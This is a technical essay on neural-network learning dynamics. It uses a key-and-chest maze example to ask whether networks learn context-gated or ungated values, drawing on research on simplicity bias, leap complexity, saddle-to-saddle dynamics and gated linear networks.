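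A result about random transformers counts more directly against the ungated form. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many strings with low sensitivity. Random weights have probability 0 of producing a function without enough strings of zero sensitivity, meaning strings where changing any single bit leaves the output the same. A function that returns the first bit of its input fails this condition, because changing that bit always changes the output. It is a purely ungated value, since it ignores every other bit. "f and c" meets the condition, because no single change matters when both are absent. However, the theorem concerns a fixed transformer reading longer and longer strings of raw bits, so it doesn't apply directly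 to an agent whose earlier layers have already reduced a whole scene to a few features.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists many rival definitions of "simple" and expects them to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. The key and the chest seem to be such an exception. "f" is simpler by polynomial degree, "f and c" is simpler by entropy, and the two have the same average sensitivity.

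### What happens as width goes to infinity

According to the capacity reply, a larger network can include a gate more easily because the gate takes up a smaller share of the units. We can test this for the prior by letting the width grow without limit.

The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. If we scale the starting weights so that the sum keeps the same typical size, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the layers widen. The outputs for several inputs together approach a Gaussian process. The prior is then determined by a single function, the kernel K(x, y), which is the average product of the network's outputs for inputs x and y. The kernel depends on the number of layers, the type of unit and the variance of the starting weights and biases, but not on the width.

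Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, worked out what these kernels favour when the inputs are −1 or +1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of a constant, a multiple of each input, a multiple of each product of two inputs, and so on. The number of inputs in a product is its degree. If F and C are the −1/+1 versions of f and c, the two values become

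ungated: ½(1 + F)

gated: ¼(1 + F + C + F·C).

The gated value needs the product F·C, which has degree 2. How often a random network contains that product depends on the kernel.

For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 7 inputs, Yang and Salman found that the constant part made up more than 80% of the variance, so a typical random network is nearly constant. They also proved that the weight on a single product never rises with degree among products of even degree, or among products of odd degree. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a comparison of F, which has degree 1, with F·C, which has degree 2. It also doesn't guarantee much of a simplicity bias. In a 32-layer network of S-shaped "erf" units with large starting weights and no biases, every product of odd degree had the same weight. Products of even degree had zero weight, so a random network of this kind never contains the interaction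 between key and chest.

For two inputs and one infinitely wide layer of ReLU units, the kernel is simple enough to calculate by hand. The following figures use a weight variance of 2 in both layers, either without biases or with biases that also have variance 2:

| | No biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance: constant | 41% | 76% |
| Share of variance: F | 25% | 11% |
| Share of variance: C | 25% | 11% |
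| Share of variance: F·C | 9% | 2% |
| Predicted value of a key without a chest | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The last row gives the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, after training only on examples where c = 1 and the value is 1 with a key and 0 without one. Yang and Salman describe the result it relies on, which is that fully training only the last layer of such a network is equivalent to standard Gaussian process inference with this kernel.

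A fully gated network would predict 0 and a fully ungated one would predict 1, so the infinitely wide network's prediction lies in between. This is because it was never trained on a maze without a chest, and its predictions on unfamiliar inputs move back towards the prior average of 0, not because it has partly learned why keys matter. Bias terms make the network treat all inputs as more similar, so more of what it learned with the chest present carries over. Training every layer involves a different kernel, which Yang and Salman found usually gives more weight to high-degree products.

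This calculation does not include width. Once a network is wide enough for the Gaussian approximation to hold, adding units leaves its prior unchanged. A modest width may be enough. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues found that predictions from the infinite-width limit closely matched what their networks of width 40 learned, and concluded that size was not an important factor in why such networks generalize at all. This counts against the third step of the capacity reply, at least before training. A gate takes up a negligible share of an infinitely wide network, but the interaction it needs still has the same 9% or 2% of the variance, so spare units do not make a gate more probable. Training can still move wide and narrow networks away from this prior in different ways.

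### How much depends on the ReLU

Changing the type of unit has a larger effect. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on earlier evidence that the simplicity bias of typical networks comes largely from ReLU units. They replaced the ReLU with a flexible curve and adjusted its shape for each dataset so that the trained networks would generalize as well as possible. For image classification this helped very little, and curves that started as a ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a smooth variant already widely used.

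The results were different when networks had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Networks with the new curves did clearly better than ReLU networks and learned more complex functions. The new curves also closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly.

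Estimating value also means predicting a number, and a key's value changes abruptly when the last chest opens. Teney and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but their results suggest that the ReLU may be a poor choice for learning such an abrupt change. They also found that the choice of activation function could affect which features of an image a network learned to use when several would have worked in training.

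The overall architecture matters too. Paren trained transformers and plain ReLU-style networks on labels that depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd number of 1s. The transformers coped better with noisy labels. The plain networks were better at learning rules involving many bits and kept improving with more data, whereas the transformers struggled with these rules even when data was plentiful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and Paren also trained them with weight decay.

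### How much of the prior survives training

All this matters only if trained networks resemble random networks that happen to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues found that small trained networks largely do. Multiplying the prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data gave a good prediction of what gradient descent learned.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the resemblance depends on the amount of data. They studied image classifiers whose weights could only be −1 or +1, and estimated the test accuracy of a typical network among all those that fit the training set perfectly. With 30 images of handwritten digits, the typical network's accuracy was 28.5%, against 58.7% for the same architecture trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank with more data in most of their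 other comparisons. Doubling the width of a hidden layer changed the typical network's accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points.

An agent may see millions of states but only a handful with a key and no chest. If only the examples that bear on the gate count, the agent is like the network with 30 images, and gradient descent's own biases could outweigh the prior. Pakman and colleagues did not test a rare condition within a large dataset, so this is an extrapolation.

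Training can also erase the effect of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of many different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fit its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned standard recipe that included weight decay, the difference vanished. A preference that depends on the size of the starting weights, like the one in the chaotic tanh networks, may therefore not last through ordinary training. Preferences that come from the architecture could last longer, because training doesn't change the architecture.

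## Why gradient descent learns the ungated response first

Whatever a network computes before training, gradient descent learns fastest the parts of the answer that remove the most error. For the key and the chest, we can calculate how much error each part removes. When chests are common, an ungated part removes nearly all of it.

### How little error the gate removes

The following calculation is original. Let q be the fraction of training states with a key and p the fraction in which a locked chest remains, and suppose that keys and chests occur independently. The gated value then splits into

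f·c = p·f + q·c − pq + (f − q)(c − p).

The first three terms are the best approximation to f·c by a sum of a function of f and a function of c. In this approximation, a key adds p in every context. The last product is the interaction term, and a network has no gate until it learns part of that term.

Learning each part removes a certain amount of average squared error. For the key term the amount is p²q(1 − q), for the chest term q²p(1 − p), and for the interaction term q(1 − q)p(1 − p). If half of all states contain a key (q = 0.5), the amounts are:

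| Fraction of states with a chest (p) | Key term | Chest term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.95 | 0.2256 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 |
| 0.99 | 0.2450 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The key term removes 19 times as much error as the interaction term at p = 0.95 and 99 times as much at p = 0.99, and at p = 1 the interaction term removes none.

A network that has learned only the additive part responds to the missing chest. At p = 0.95, it values a state with a leftover key but no chest at 0.475 and a state with neither at −0.475, which average to the correct value of 0. But an agent deciding whether to pick up a key compares two states with the same chests, so the chest term cancels and picking up the useless key still raises the estimate by 0.95.

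The interaction term is also slow to learn. Suppose a linear model receives f − q, c − p and their product as inputs. Gradient descent then moves each coefficient toward its final value at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the product's coefficient takes 21 times as long as the key's to get equally close to its final value. The factor is 101 at p = 0.99 and only 4 at p = 0.5. A real network usually has to build the product out of its units first, which takes longer still.

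Language models learn in a similar order. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing for the study of training dynamics, describes evidence that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then triples. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. But *Position* notes that the bias may actually be towards patterns that are frequent in the data, which are often simple too. The table partly separates the two explanations. Frequency gives the key term its large advantage at p = 0.95, but at p = 0.5 all three terms remove the same amount of error, so any remaining delay in learning the product must come from the difficulty of computing it.

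### Which gates are easy to find

That difficulty varies greatly between gates. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure it by leap complexity. The products of −1/+1 inputs that make up a function can be put in any order, and each product then adds some number of inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest as small as possible.

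For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1 because each term adds one new input. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4 because it introduces all four inputs at once. A network with small random weights gets only a weak signal about the inputs of a long product. With d inputs in total, the initial signal for each input in a product of k is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100 and k = 4, that is one thousandth of the signal for an input that matters by itself. In the first function, the network can learn z₁ from its strong signal, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on.

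Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning takes about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps when each step uses one new example and only a few of the d inputs matter. To apply this to gates, we again use F and C for the −1/+1 versions of f and c. The step counts below are for d = 100 and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Gate | Value as a sum of products | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is useful while a chest remains | ¼(1 + F + C + F·C) | 1 | 100 |
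| Context reverses the effect of the key | F·C | 2 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 context signals | ¼(1 + F + P + F·P), P = C₁C₂C₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| Parity of 5 context signals | the same, with P = C₁C₂C₃C₄C₅ | 5 | 100,000,000 |

A parity gate opens or closes depending on whether an even or odd number of context signals are negative. A single signal therefore helps predict the gate's state only when combined with all the others. A parity gate with k context signals has leap k.

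The ordinary gate has leap 1, and so does a gate that requires several conditions at once, because its expansion also contains every shorter product. Learning the ungated response F is therefore an early step towards learning the gated response F·C. Once the network has learned that keys are good, it can more easily learn when they are good. Premise 4 of the simplicity argument, that the ungated form reduces the loss sooner, is right, but it doesn't follow that training stops there.

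Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result than the conjecture. Their proof covers a two-layer network trained one layer at a time on Gaussian inputs, with an added step that stops the weights from growing too large. The targets are sums of nested products, each adding a leap of at least 2. In their experiments with ordinary training, the error stayed on long plateaus and then dropped suddenly, as predicted. They also proved that when inputs are −1 or +1, any method that learns only from noisy correlations with the labels needs at least on the order of d^leap queries.

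The conjecture excludes some special cases, such as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, whose symmetry keeps the weights on the three inputs equal for a long time. "f and c" is also symmetric, but this should not be a problem, because a single ReLU unit can compute it with equal weights on f and c.

Other training methods may need fewer steps. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that reusing examples or changing the loss function can overcome the usual limits. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a refined version of the leap for Gaussian data, which is never larger than the original. By contrast, *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) shows that a standard greedy method for growing decision trees needs exponentially many examples in d when the leap exceeds 1.

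Unbalanced inputs make a parity easier as well. The leap above assumes that each input is −1 or +1 equally often. If C is +1 in 95% of states, its average is 0.9, and

F·C = 0.9·F + F·(C − 0.9).

The network can now start with F and learn the gate one input at a time, but the ungated response also becomes a better early guess. Paren describes an earlier proof by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities from suitably unbalanced inputs. The title of *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) states a broader result of this kind.

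Parities with balanced inputs remain hard in practice. When Paren kept the number of training steps fixed, giving transformers more distinct examples could lower their accuracy. Their accuracy on the training examples was low too, which shows that they were learning the parity too slowly to finish in time, rather than failing to generalize.

### One unit at a time

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace the plateaus to saddles, points where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has learned as much as it can, so its gradient is zero. If we add a second unit with all its weights at zero, the network still computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The same holds if we instead split the original unit into two copies and divide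 its output weight between them.

Every stopping point of a narrow network also exists in every wider network of the same kind, usually as a saddle. A wide network can also behave like a narrow one for a long time, because units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit.

Training from small weights often moves from saddle to saddle. The network first approaches the saddle at the best solution available to one unit and stays near it for a while, with the error almost constant. Then another unit, or occasionally several, begins to contribute, and the error drops quickly until the network approaches the next saddle.

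The reason the other units don't contribute sooner depends on the architecture. In a linear network, which computes only weighted sums, the weights grow exponentially along each pattern in the data, and fastest along the pattern most correlated with the target. All the units learn that pattern together, so they act as a single unit.

In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, small differences between units grow instead, so one unit dominates while the rest are still small. The simplest example is a weight v that grows at rate v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). A weight that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99. By then, a weight that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.083.

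This difference determines how width affects the plateaus. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, extra units barely changed the learning curves of linear networks, where the data determined the speed of learning, but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention in transformers. In linear self-attention, the delay comes from gaps between the units' starting weights, and drawing more weights from the same distribution leaves smaller gaps. This supports a limited form of the capacity reply, because extra width can make a later stage of learning happen sooner in some architectures, though it doesn't change the order of the stages.

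Zhang and colleagues define a simple function as one that needs few units. By that definition, the ungated value is no simpler than the gated one in a ReLU network, because each takes one unit. Which one the network learns first depends on the direction of the first unit's input weights. These weights start small and, to a first approximation, grow in proportion to each input's covariance with the true value, which is pq(1 − q) for the key and pq(1 − p) for the chest. At q = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the key's covariance is ten times the chest's, so the unit is almost ungated at first. If p is also 0.5, the covariances are equal, and the weights grow in the direction needed for the gated value. If mazes without chests are common in training, the network might therefore skip most of the ungated stage.

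The theory's results about saddles hold for deep networks, but its analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks of particular kinds. Two-layer tanh networks generally don't seem to follow the pattern, and large random starting weights shorten or remove the plateaus.

### Rules before exceptions

A recent experiment closely resembles the key-and-chest example. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught people and small ReLU networks to classify eight drawings of bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in three yes-or-no features. One feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and a particular combination of the other two features reversed it for the remaining two bugs. In this report's terms, this is a gate with leap 1 that reverses a response in a quarter of cases.

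The networks learned the rule first. When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed throughout, accuracy passed 60% after a median of 48 trials on the rule-following bugs and 144 on the exceptions. All 63 networks did worse than chance on the exceptions at some point early in training, which means they were applying the ungated rule to them. After 240 trials, 41% of the networks followed the rule with its exceptions and 40% still followed the rule alone. People showed a similar early dip, with 44% accuracy on exceptions in the first block of trials.

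The order of the examples also mattered:

| Order of training | Networks that learned the exceptions | People who learned the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 51% | 65% |
| Constant mixture | 41% | 44% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 29% | 19% |

Part of this difference came from what the learners had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network a final block with the same mixture, the disadvantage of seeing exceptions early disappeared, and the advantage of seeing them late shrank but remained.

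An agent that is learning to open chests may encounter states in the helpful order automatically. At first it rarely opens the last chest, so it seldom sees a leftover key. Leftover keys become more common as it improves, after it has learned that keys are good.

Early learning can still leave a small handicap. Rubruck and colleagues explain that a network responds very little to features it has discarded, so the gradients that could restore them are weak. They trained some networks on a one-feature rule before the main task, which reduced their internal description of the bugs to almost a single dimension. Other networks first learned a rule that required two features. With a constant mixture of examples, the networks that started with one feature later classified 70.8% of exceptions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the others.

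### Learned first or kept for good

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' influential 2020 paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, seemed to show a much more lasting preference for simple features. They built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They called a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces could separate the classes using that feature alone. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others together changed almost nothing, even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

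The result was the same for images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. These experiments resemble training with c = 1 throughout, because the simple feature alone removes all the error.

Gradient descent may not be the only cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites a later estimate by Chiang and colleagues that, in an example from Shah's paper, the simple solution occupies about a million times as much volume as the complex one. The outcome is also not inevitable. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis used a modified method called projected gradient descent. Networks from its later rounds carried substantially more information about the harder image than those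 from its early rounds.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the capacity reply. They made the simple feature correct only 95% of the time and kept the complex features perfect. Networks up to 300 units wide still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. So the networks had enough capacity to learn a useful correction, but they never learned it.

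Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found the opposite. They also trained networks on data with a simple feature that usually matched the label and a harder one that always did. The networks often learned the simple feature first but eventually learned the harder one perfectly, even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples.

The difference is most likely due to the supply of training data. Qiu and colleagues used new examples at every step, so exceptions to the simple feature kept causing errors until the network learned the harder feature. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, and their networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of it correctly. The simple feature allows only 95%, which suggests that the networks had memorized most of the exceptions. Memorizing a few leftover keys would likewise remove the training error without producing a gate. Marty, Elmoznino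 and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data can shift a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature.

Correction takes longer when exceptions are rare. If the simple feature agrees with the harder one in a fraction λ of examples, Qiu and colleagues calculate that learning the simple one multiplies the gradient towards the harder one by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. As p rises from 0.5, the error removed by the interaction term shrinks by the same factor. The two calculations use different loss functions, but both predict that the delay grows sharply as leftover keys become rarer and becomes infinite only when there are none.

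A network may keep the simple feature it learned first even after it has learned the harder, correct one. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, separate groups of units learned the two features. When the features usually agreed, the units for the simple feature kept their weights after the network had mastered the harder one, even with a penalty on the weights. When the features agreed in only about 60% of examples, the simple feature faded.

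A network could store the value of a key in the same way. Since f·c = f − f·(1 − c), it could keep the original ungated value and learn a separate correction that cancels it when no chest remains. Such a network would behave correctly throughout training, but if the correction failed in an unfamiliar maze, the full value of the key would return. This would not happen in a network that had replaced the ungated value with ReLU(f + c − 1), because no ungated value would remain. This goes beyond what Qiu and colleagues tested, because their two features depended on different inputs, while both parts of the key's value depend on f.

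They also weakened the leftover feature by retraining only the last layer, using examples in which the two features agreed half the time. This greatly reduced the weights from the units for the simple feature relative to the weights from other units. A small number of these balanced examples was enough for most of the improvement. For the key, this would mean showing the network as many leftover keys as useful ones after it has learned to detect the chest.

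## Why pathways shared between contexts win the race

An agent usually meets keys in many settings, which gives broad responses a further advantage. A weight used in every setting is corrected in all of them, so it changes faster than a weight used in only one. The shared weight may then remove most of the error before the specialized weights have changed much.

### Pathways and supplied gates

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out this effect for gated deep linear networks, which are linear networks with several layers and with switches on the layers and the connections between them. A pathway is a route from an input to an output, open for an example only if every switch along it is on. The researchers choose the switch settings for each example in advance, so training changes only the weights.

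The network is linear for any single example, but different examples can open different pathways. In one small case, the network receives two numbers and must output the first in one context and the second in the other. With a single pathway that is always open, it learns to output the average of the two numbers in both contexts, whereas two pathways, each open in one context, let it solve the task exactly.

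Gradient descent works out the change to a weight in three steps:

1. For each pathway through the weight, take the examples that open the pathway and measure how strongly its input correlates with the target output.
2. Subtract the part of this correlation that the network's current output already accounts for. The remainder is the pathway's error.
3. Multiply the error by the other weights along the pathway, then add up the results for all pathways through the weight.

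The switches matter only in the first two steps, where they determine which examples count. Each pathway therefore learns like a linear network with its own dataset. Sharing helps because, in the third step, a weight on many pathways receives a sum of many terms.

### How much faster a shared pathway learns

The paper's main example is a routing problem with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. Each of the M² tasks is to carry information from one input group to one output group and ignore the rest. The correct mapping is the same for every pair. The network has input, hidden and output weights, and the tasks can either share hidden weights or have their own.

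Let P be the number of tasks that share one set of hidden weights. Saxe and colleagues reduce the network to two equations for each pattern in the data:

τ·dB₁/dt = (√P/M²)·B₂B₁·(S − B₂B₁²D)

τ·dB₂/dt = (P/M²)·B₁²·(S − B₂B₁²D)

B₁ is the strength of the pattern in the input weights, and the equations assume the same strength in the output weights. B₂ is its strength in the hidden weights. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the outputs along this pattern, D measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale. The expression in brackets is the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₂B₁² = S/D.

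If every task has its own pathway, P = 1 and the factors in front are both 1/M². If all tasks share, P = M² and the factors are 1/M and 1. For M = 10:

| Tasks sharing a pathway (P) | Factor for input and output weights | Factor for hidden weights | Relative speed of the whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 21.5 |

The last column is an original calculation. It compares pathways of equal total strength B₂B₁² whose weights start in the proportion B₂² = √P·B₁². The equations preserve this proportion, and the speed is then proportional to P^(2/3).

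In what Saxe and colleagues call a race, shared and dedicated pathways in the same network all reduce the same error. The shared pathway eliminates that error first, so the dedicated pathways stop growing while they are still weak.

To find out when sharing wins, they trained each input group with only some of the output groups and tested the network on the remaining combinations, which shared weights can handle but dedicated pathways can't. With M = 10, the network reliably succeeded on new combinations once training covered about 40% of them. The threshold was similar for 10,000 tasks built from images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1,600 built from small photographs (CIFAR-10). When training covers fewer combinations, a shared pathway receives gradient from fewer tasks, so its lead is smaller.

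Sharing helps in the routing task because the same mapping is correct in every context. The same mechanism could also make a network value a key in a maze where the key has no use.

The winning pathway may not carry the whole signal if training uses large steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied parallel pathways without gates. With small steps, the pathway that started slightly ahead ended up carrying the whole signal. With large steps, it also took the lead, but the network then began to overshoot because a solution that relies on one pathway is more sensitive to changes in the weights. The oscillations moved part of the signal back to the other pathways. For H equal pathways of L layers each, spreading the signal evenly multiplies this sensitivity by H^(2/L − 1), which is 0.79 for two three-layer pathways and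 1 for any number of two-layer pathways. Kim and Lee saw the same behaviour in a small tanh network. They did not test pathways that serve different numbers of contexts, so it is uncertain whether large steps would also help a dedicated pathway survive.

### A context in which the key is worth nothing

The routing result compares a pathway that serves many useful contexts with one that serves few. For the key, the question is instead whether a pathway also learns faster by being open where the key is useless. The following original calculation suggests that it does not.

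Suppose that one pathway is always open and another is open only while a chest remains. Both receive only f, the signal for a key, and they contribute u·f and g·f to the value. As before, q is the fraction of states with a key and p the fraction with a chest. If each pathway has two layers of equal strength, then, with time measured in units of τ,

du/dt = 2qu·(p − u − pg)

dg/dt = 2pqg·(1 − u − g).

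While u and g are small, both grow at the same rate, 2pq, because states without a chest have a value of 0 and so add nothing to the correlation between key and value. As u grows, the always-open pathway starts to cause errors on leftover keys, and the gated pathway slowly overtakes it.

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.95, both pathways grow from a strength of 0.001 to about 0.45 in 9 units of time. A leftover key is then worth about 0.45 to the network, and that value takes roughly another 200 units of time to fall to 0.1. If p = 1, it never falls, and the starting weights determine how much of the value stays ungated.

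If a key were harmful in some contexts, say because picking it up set off an alarm, those contexts would reduce the always-open pathway's correlation, and the gated pathway would lead from the start. So the race favours sharing between contexts where a feature is good, but works against sharing between those contexts and ones where it is harmful. Contexts where the feature is merely useless are an intermediate case, in which the ungated value can last a long time.

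This calculation favors the gate because it assumes the network already has one. In a ReLU unit, the same weights determine both whether the unit is active and what it outputs, so a larger weight on the key also makes the unit more likely to activate when no chest remains.

### Lazy and rich training

Shared pathways came to dominate only when the starting weights were small. Small starting weights lead to rich training, which reshapes the network's internal features, while large ones lead to lazy training, which barely changes those features and mostly adjusts how the network combines them. In the routing task, both kinds of network learned the combinations they were trained on, but only the rich ones succeeded on new combinations. The lazy networks kept a different random representation for each input group, so what they learned for one group did not carry over to another.

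Lazy training does not necessarily prevent ungated values. In the routing task, each input group has its own input units, so even random features distinguish the groups. But in the mazes, a key produces the same input with or without a chest. In the infinite-width limit, where training can be lazy, much of the key's value carried over to mazes without chests.

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, studied a task closer to the key example. A ReLU network received an image of a blob and had to judge its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Both contexts used the same images, and a separate input indicated the context. In lazy networks, the hidden units represented both positions in both contexts. In rich networks, they largely suppressed the position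 that didn't matter in the current context.

The rich networks did this by using hidden units as gates. Up to about 60% of their hidden units responded in only one context. These units tended to have a positive weight from that context's signal and a negative weight from the other's, so the ReLU switched them off in the other context. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks performed better with noisy inputs. Adding a penalty on the weights produced the rich solution even from large starting weights, so ordinary weight decay may encourage it.

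The two results are compatible. Rich training produced shared features in the routing task, where the contexts required the same mapping, and gates in the blob task, where they required conflicting responses. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) similarly suggests that task-specific representations arise where a network has to limit interference between tasks.

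### What ReLU networks build for themselves

The supplied gates and the two-context task don't show how a ReLU network divides up a larger number of contexts. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) answered this by finding gated linear networks that behave like ReLU networks throughout training. Such a match always exists, because each unit's gate can be set to "on" whenever the ReLU's output is positive, but it explains something only if a few pathways are enough to reproduce the ReLU network's behavior.

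The first example shows that speed can matter more than simplicity. It has four points whose first two coordinates are each −1 or +1. The label is +1 if these coordinates differ and −1 if they match. The third coordinate is Δ for positive points and −Δ for negative ones, so for any Δ above 0, a straight boundary based on the third coordinate alone separates the two classes.

They compared two gated networks. One has a pathway for each label and uses only the third coordinate. The other has a pathway for each of the four points. The speed of a pathway is proportional to the strength of the correlation between its input and the target, which is

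Δ/2 for the first network, and √(1/8 + Δ²/16) for the second.

Setting these equal gives 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², so the two are equally fast at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network was faster. At Δ = 0.5, the four-pathway solution is 1.5 times as fast, and the ReLU network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would be enough.

This is evidence against a strict reading of premise 2 of the simplicity argument, that gradient descent settles on the simpler of two functions that fit. Gradient descent can favor a more complex feature if the simple one has a weak signal. The ungated value usually has a strong signal, but that advantage comes from correlation, not simplicity.

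In the second example, the network receives an object and one of three contexts, and has to output the object's properties. Some properties hold in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found that the ReLU network matched a gated network with four pathways. A common pathway was open for every example and learned the average output. Each of the other three was open in two of the three contexts and learned to correct that average.

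No hidden unit was specific to one context. A gated network with single-context pathways learned more slowly and didn't match the ReLU network. When the researchers trained all six possible contextual pathways together, the three single-context ones stayed inactive. With four and five contexts, there was again one common pathway, plus as many contextual pathways as contexts, each open in all but one context. With two contexts, a pathway open in all but one is open in just one, which fits the single-context units that Flesch and colleagues found.

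Jarvis and colleagues gave a partial proof of why the broad pathways win. Removing inputs or outputs from a pathway's dataset can never strengthen its leading pattern, so it can never speed up learning. Adding examples to the common pathway does speed up its learning, but this step requires that the inputs and outputs have no negative values. They used a simulation for the last step, which compares pathways open in one context with pathways open in two.

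Adding a second hidden layer made the network learn the corrections long after the shared response. The common pathway aligned with the data around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the contextual pathways only around epoch 12,000. The loss fell in steps, much as it does in saddle-to-saddle learning. The common pathway can add a constant for each context, but it can't change an object's effect between contexts. If a network learned to value keys in this way and training stopped between the two stages, it would value a key equally in every context.

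### Correct answers by cancellation

After both stages, the single-layer network gives the right outputs in every context, although none of its pathways does so alone. The following figures are original and show how this works for a key that is useful in only one of three kinds of maze. The common pathway learns the average value, 1/3, and the other pathways have to supply the difference:

| Pathway | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
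|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Open in mazes 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | closed |
| Open in mazes 1 and 3 | 1/3 | closed | 1/3 |
| Open in mazes 2 and 3 | closed | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In maze 2, two positive contributions cancel a negative one twice as large as either. If we add two more keys, one useful only in maze 2 and one only in maze 3, the outputs of any two contextual pathways have a normalized overlap of −1/2. Jarvis and colleagues derived the same figure for their three-context network, and they warn that upsetting the balance between the pathways would cause errors.

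Their experiments trained networks on every context, so we can only infer what such a network would do in an unfamiliar one. A fourth kind of maze might open any combination of the contextual pathways. If it opens none, the key is worth 1/3. If it opens all three, the key is still worth 1/3, because their contributions sum to zero. If it opens only the two positive ones, the key is worth 1, as in maze 1. If it opens only the negative one, the key is worth −1/3, and the agent would avoid it.

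The sum is zero for any number of contexts, because corrections to an average always add up to zero. If a new maze opens all or none of the contextual pathways, the network therefore gives the key its average value in training. If the key was useful in nine mazes out of ten, that average is 0.9, nearly the ungated value. A network can have working gates for every context it has seen and still overvalue the key in a new one. It would do better if the new maze contained a familiar sign that no chest remains, because that sign could open the same pathways as in training.

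Flesch and colleagues found something similar when they switched off the context-specific units in rich networks. Accuracy fell to about 70%, the level a single boundary for both contexts would achieve. Switching off the units that ignored context made no difference. So these networks, like those of Qiu and colleagues, had kept a simple response they did not need, and it determined their behaviour once the context-specific units were off. However, removing units is a harsher change than a new maze.

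### Gates that are hard to see

The activity of a network's hidden units is an unreliable way to tell whether it has a gate, because the size of a signal there is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output.

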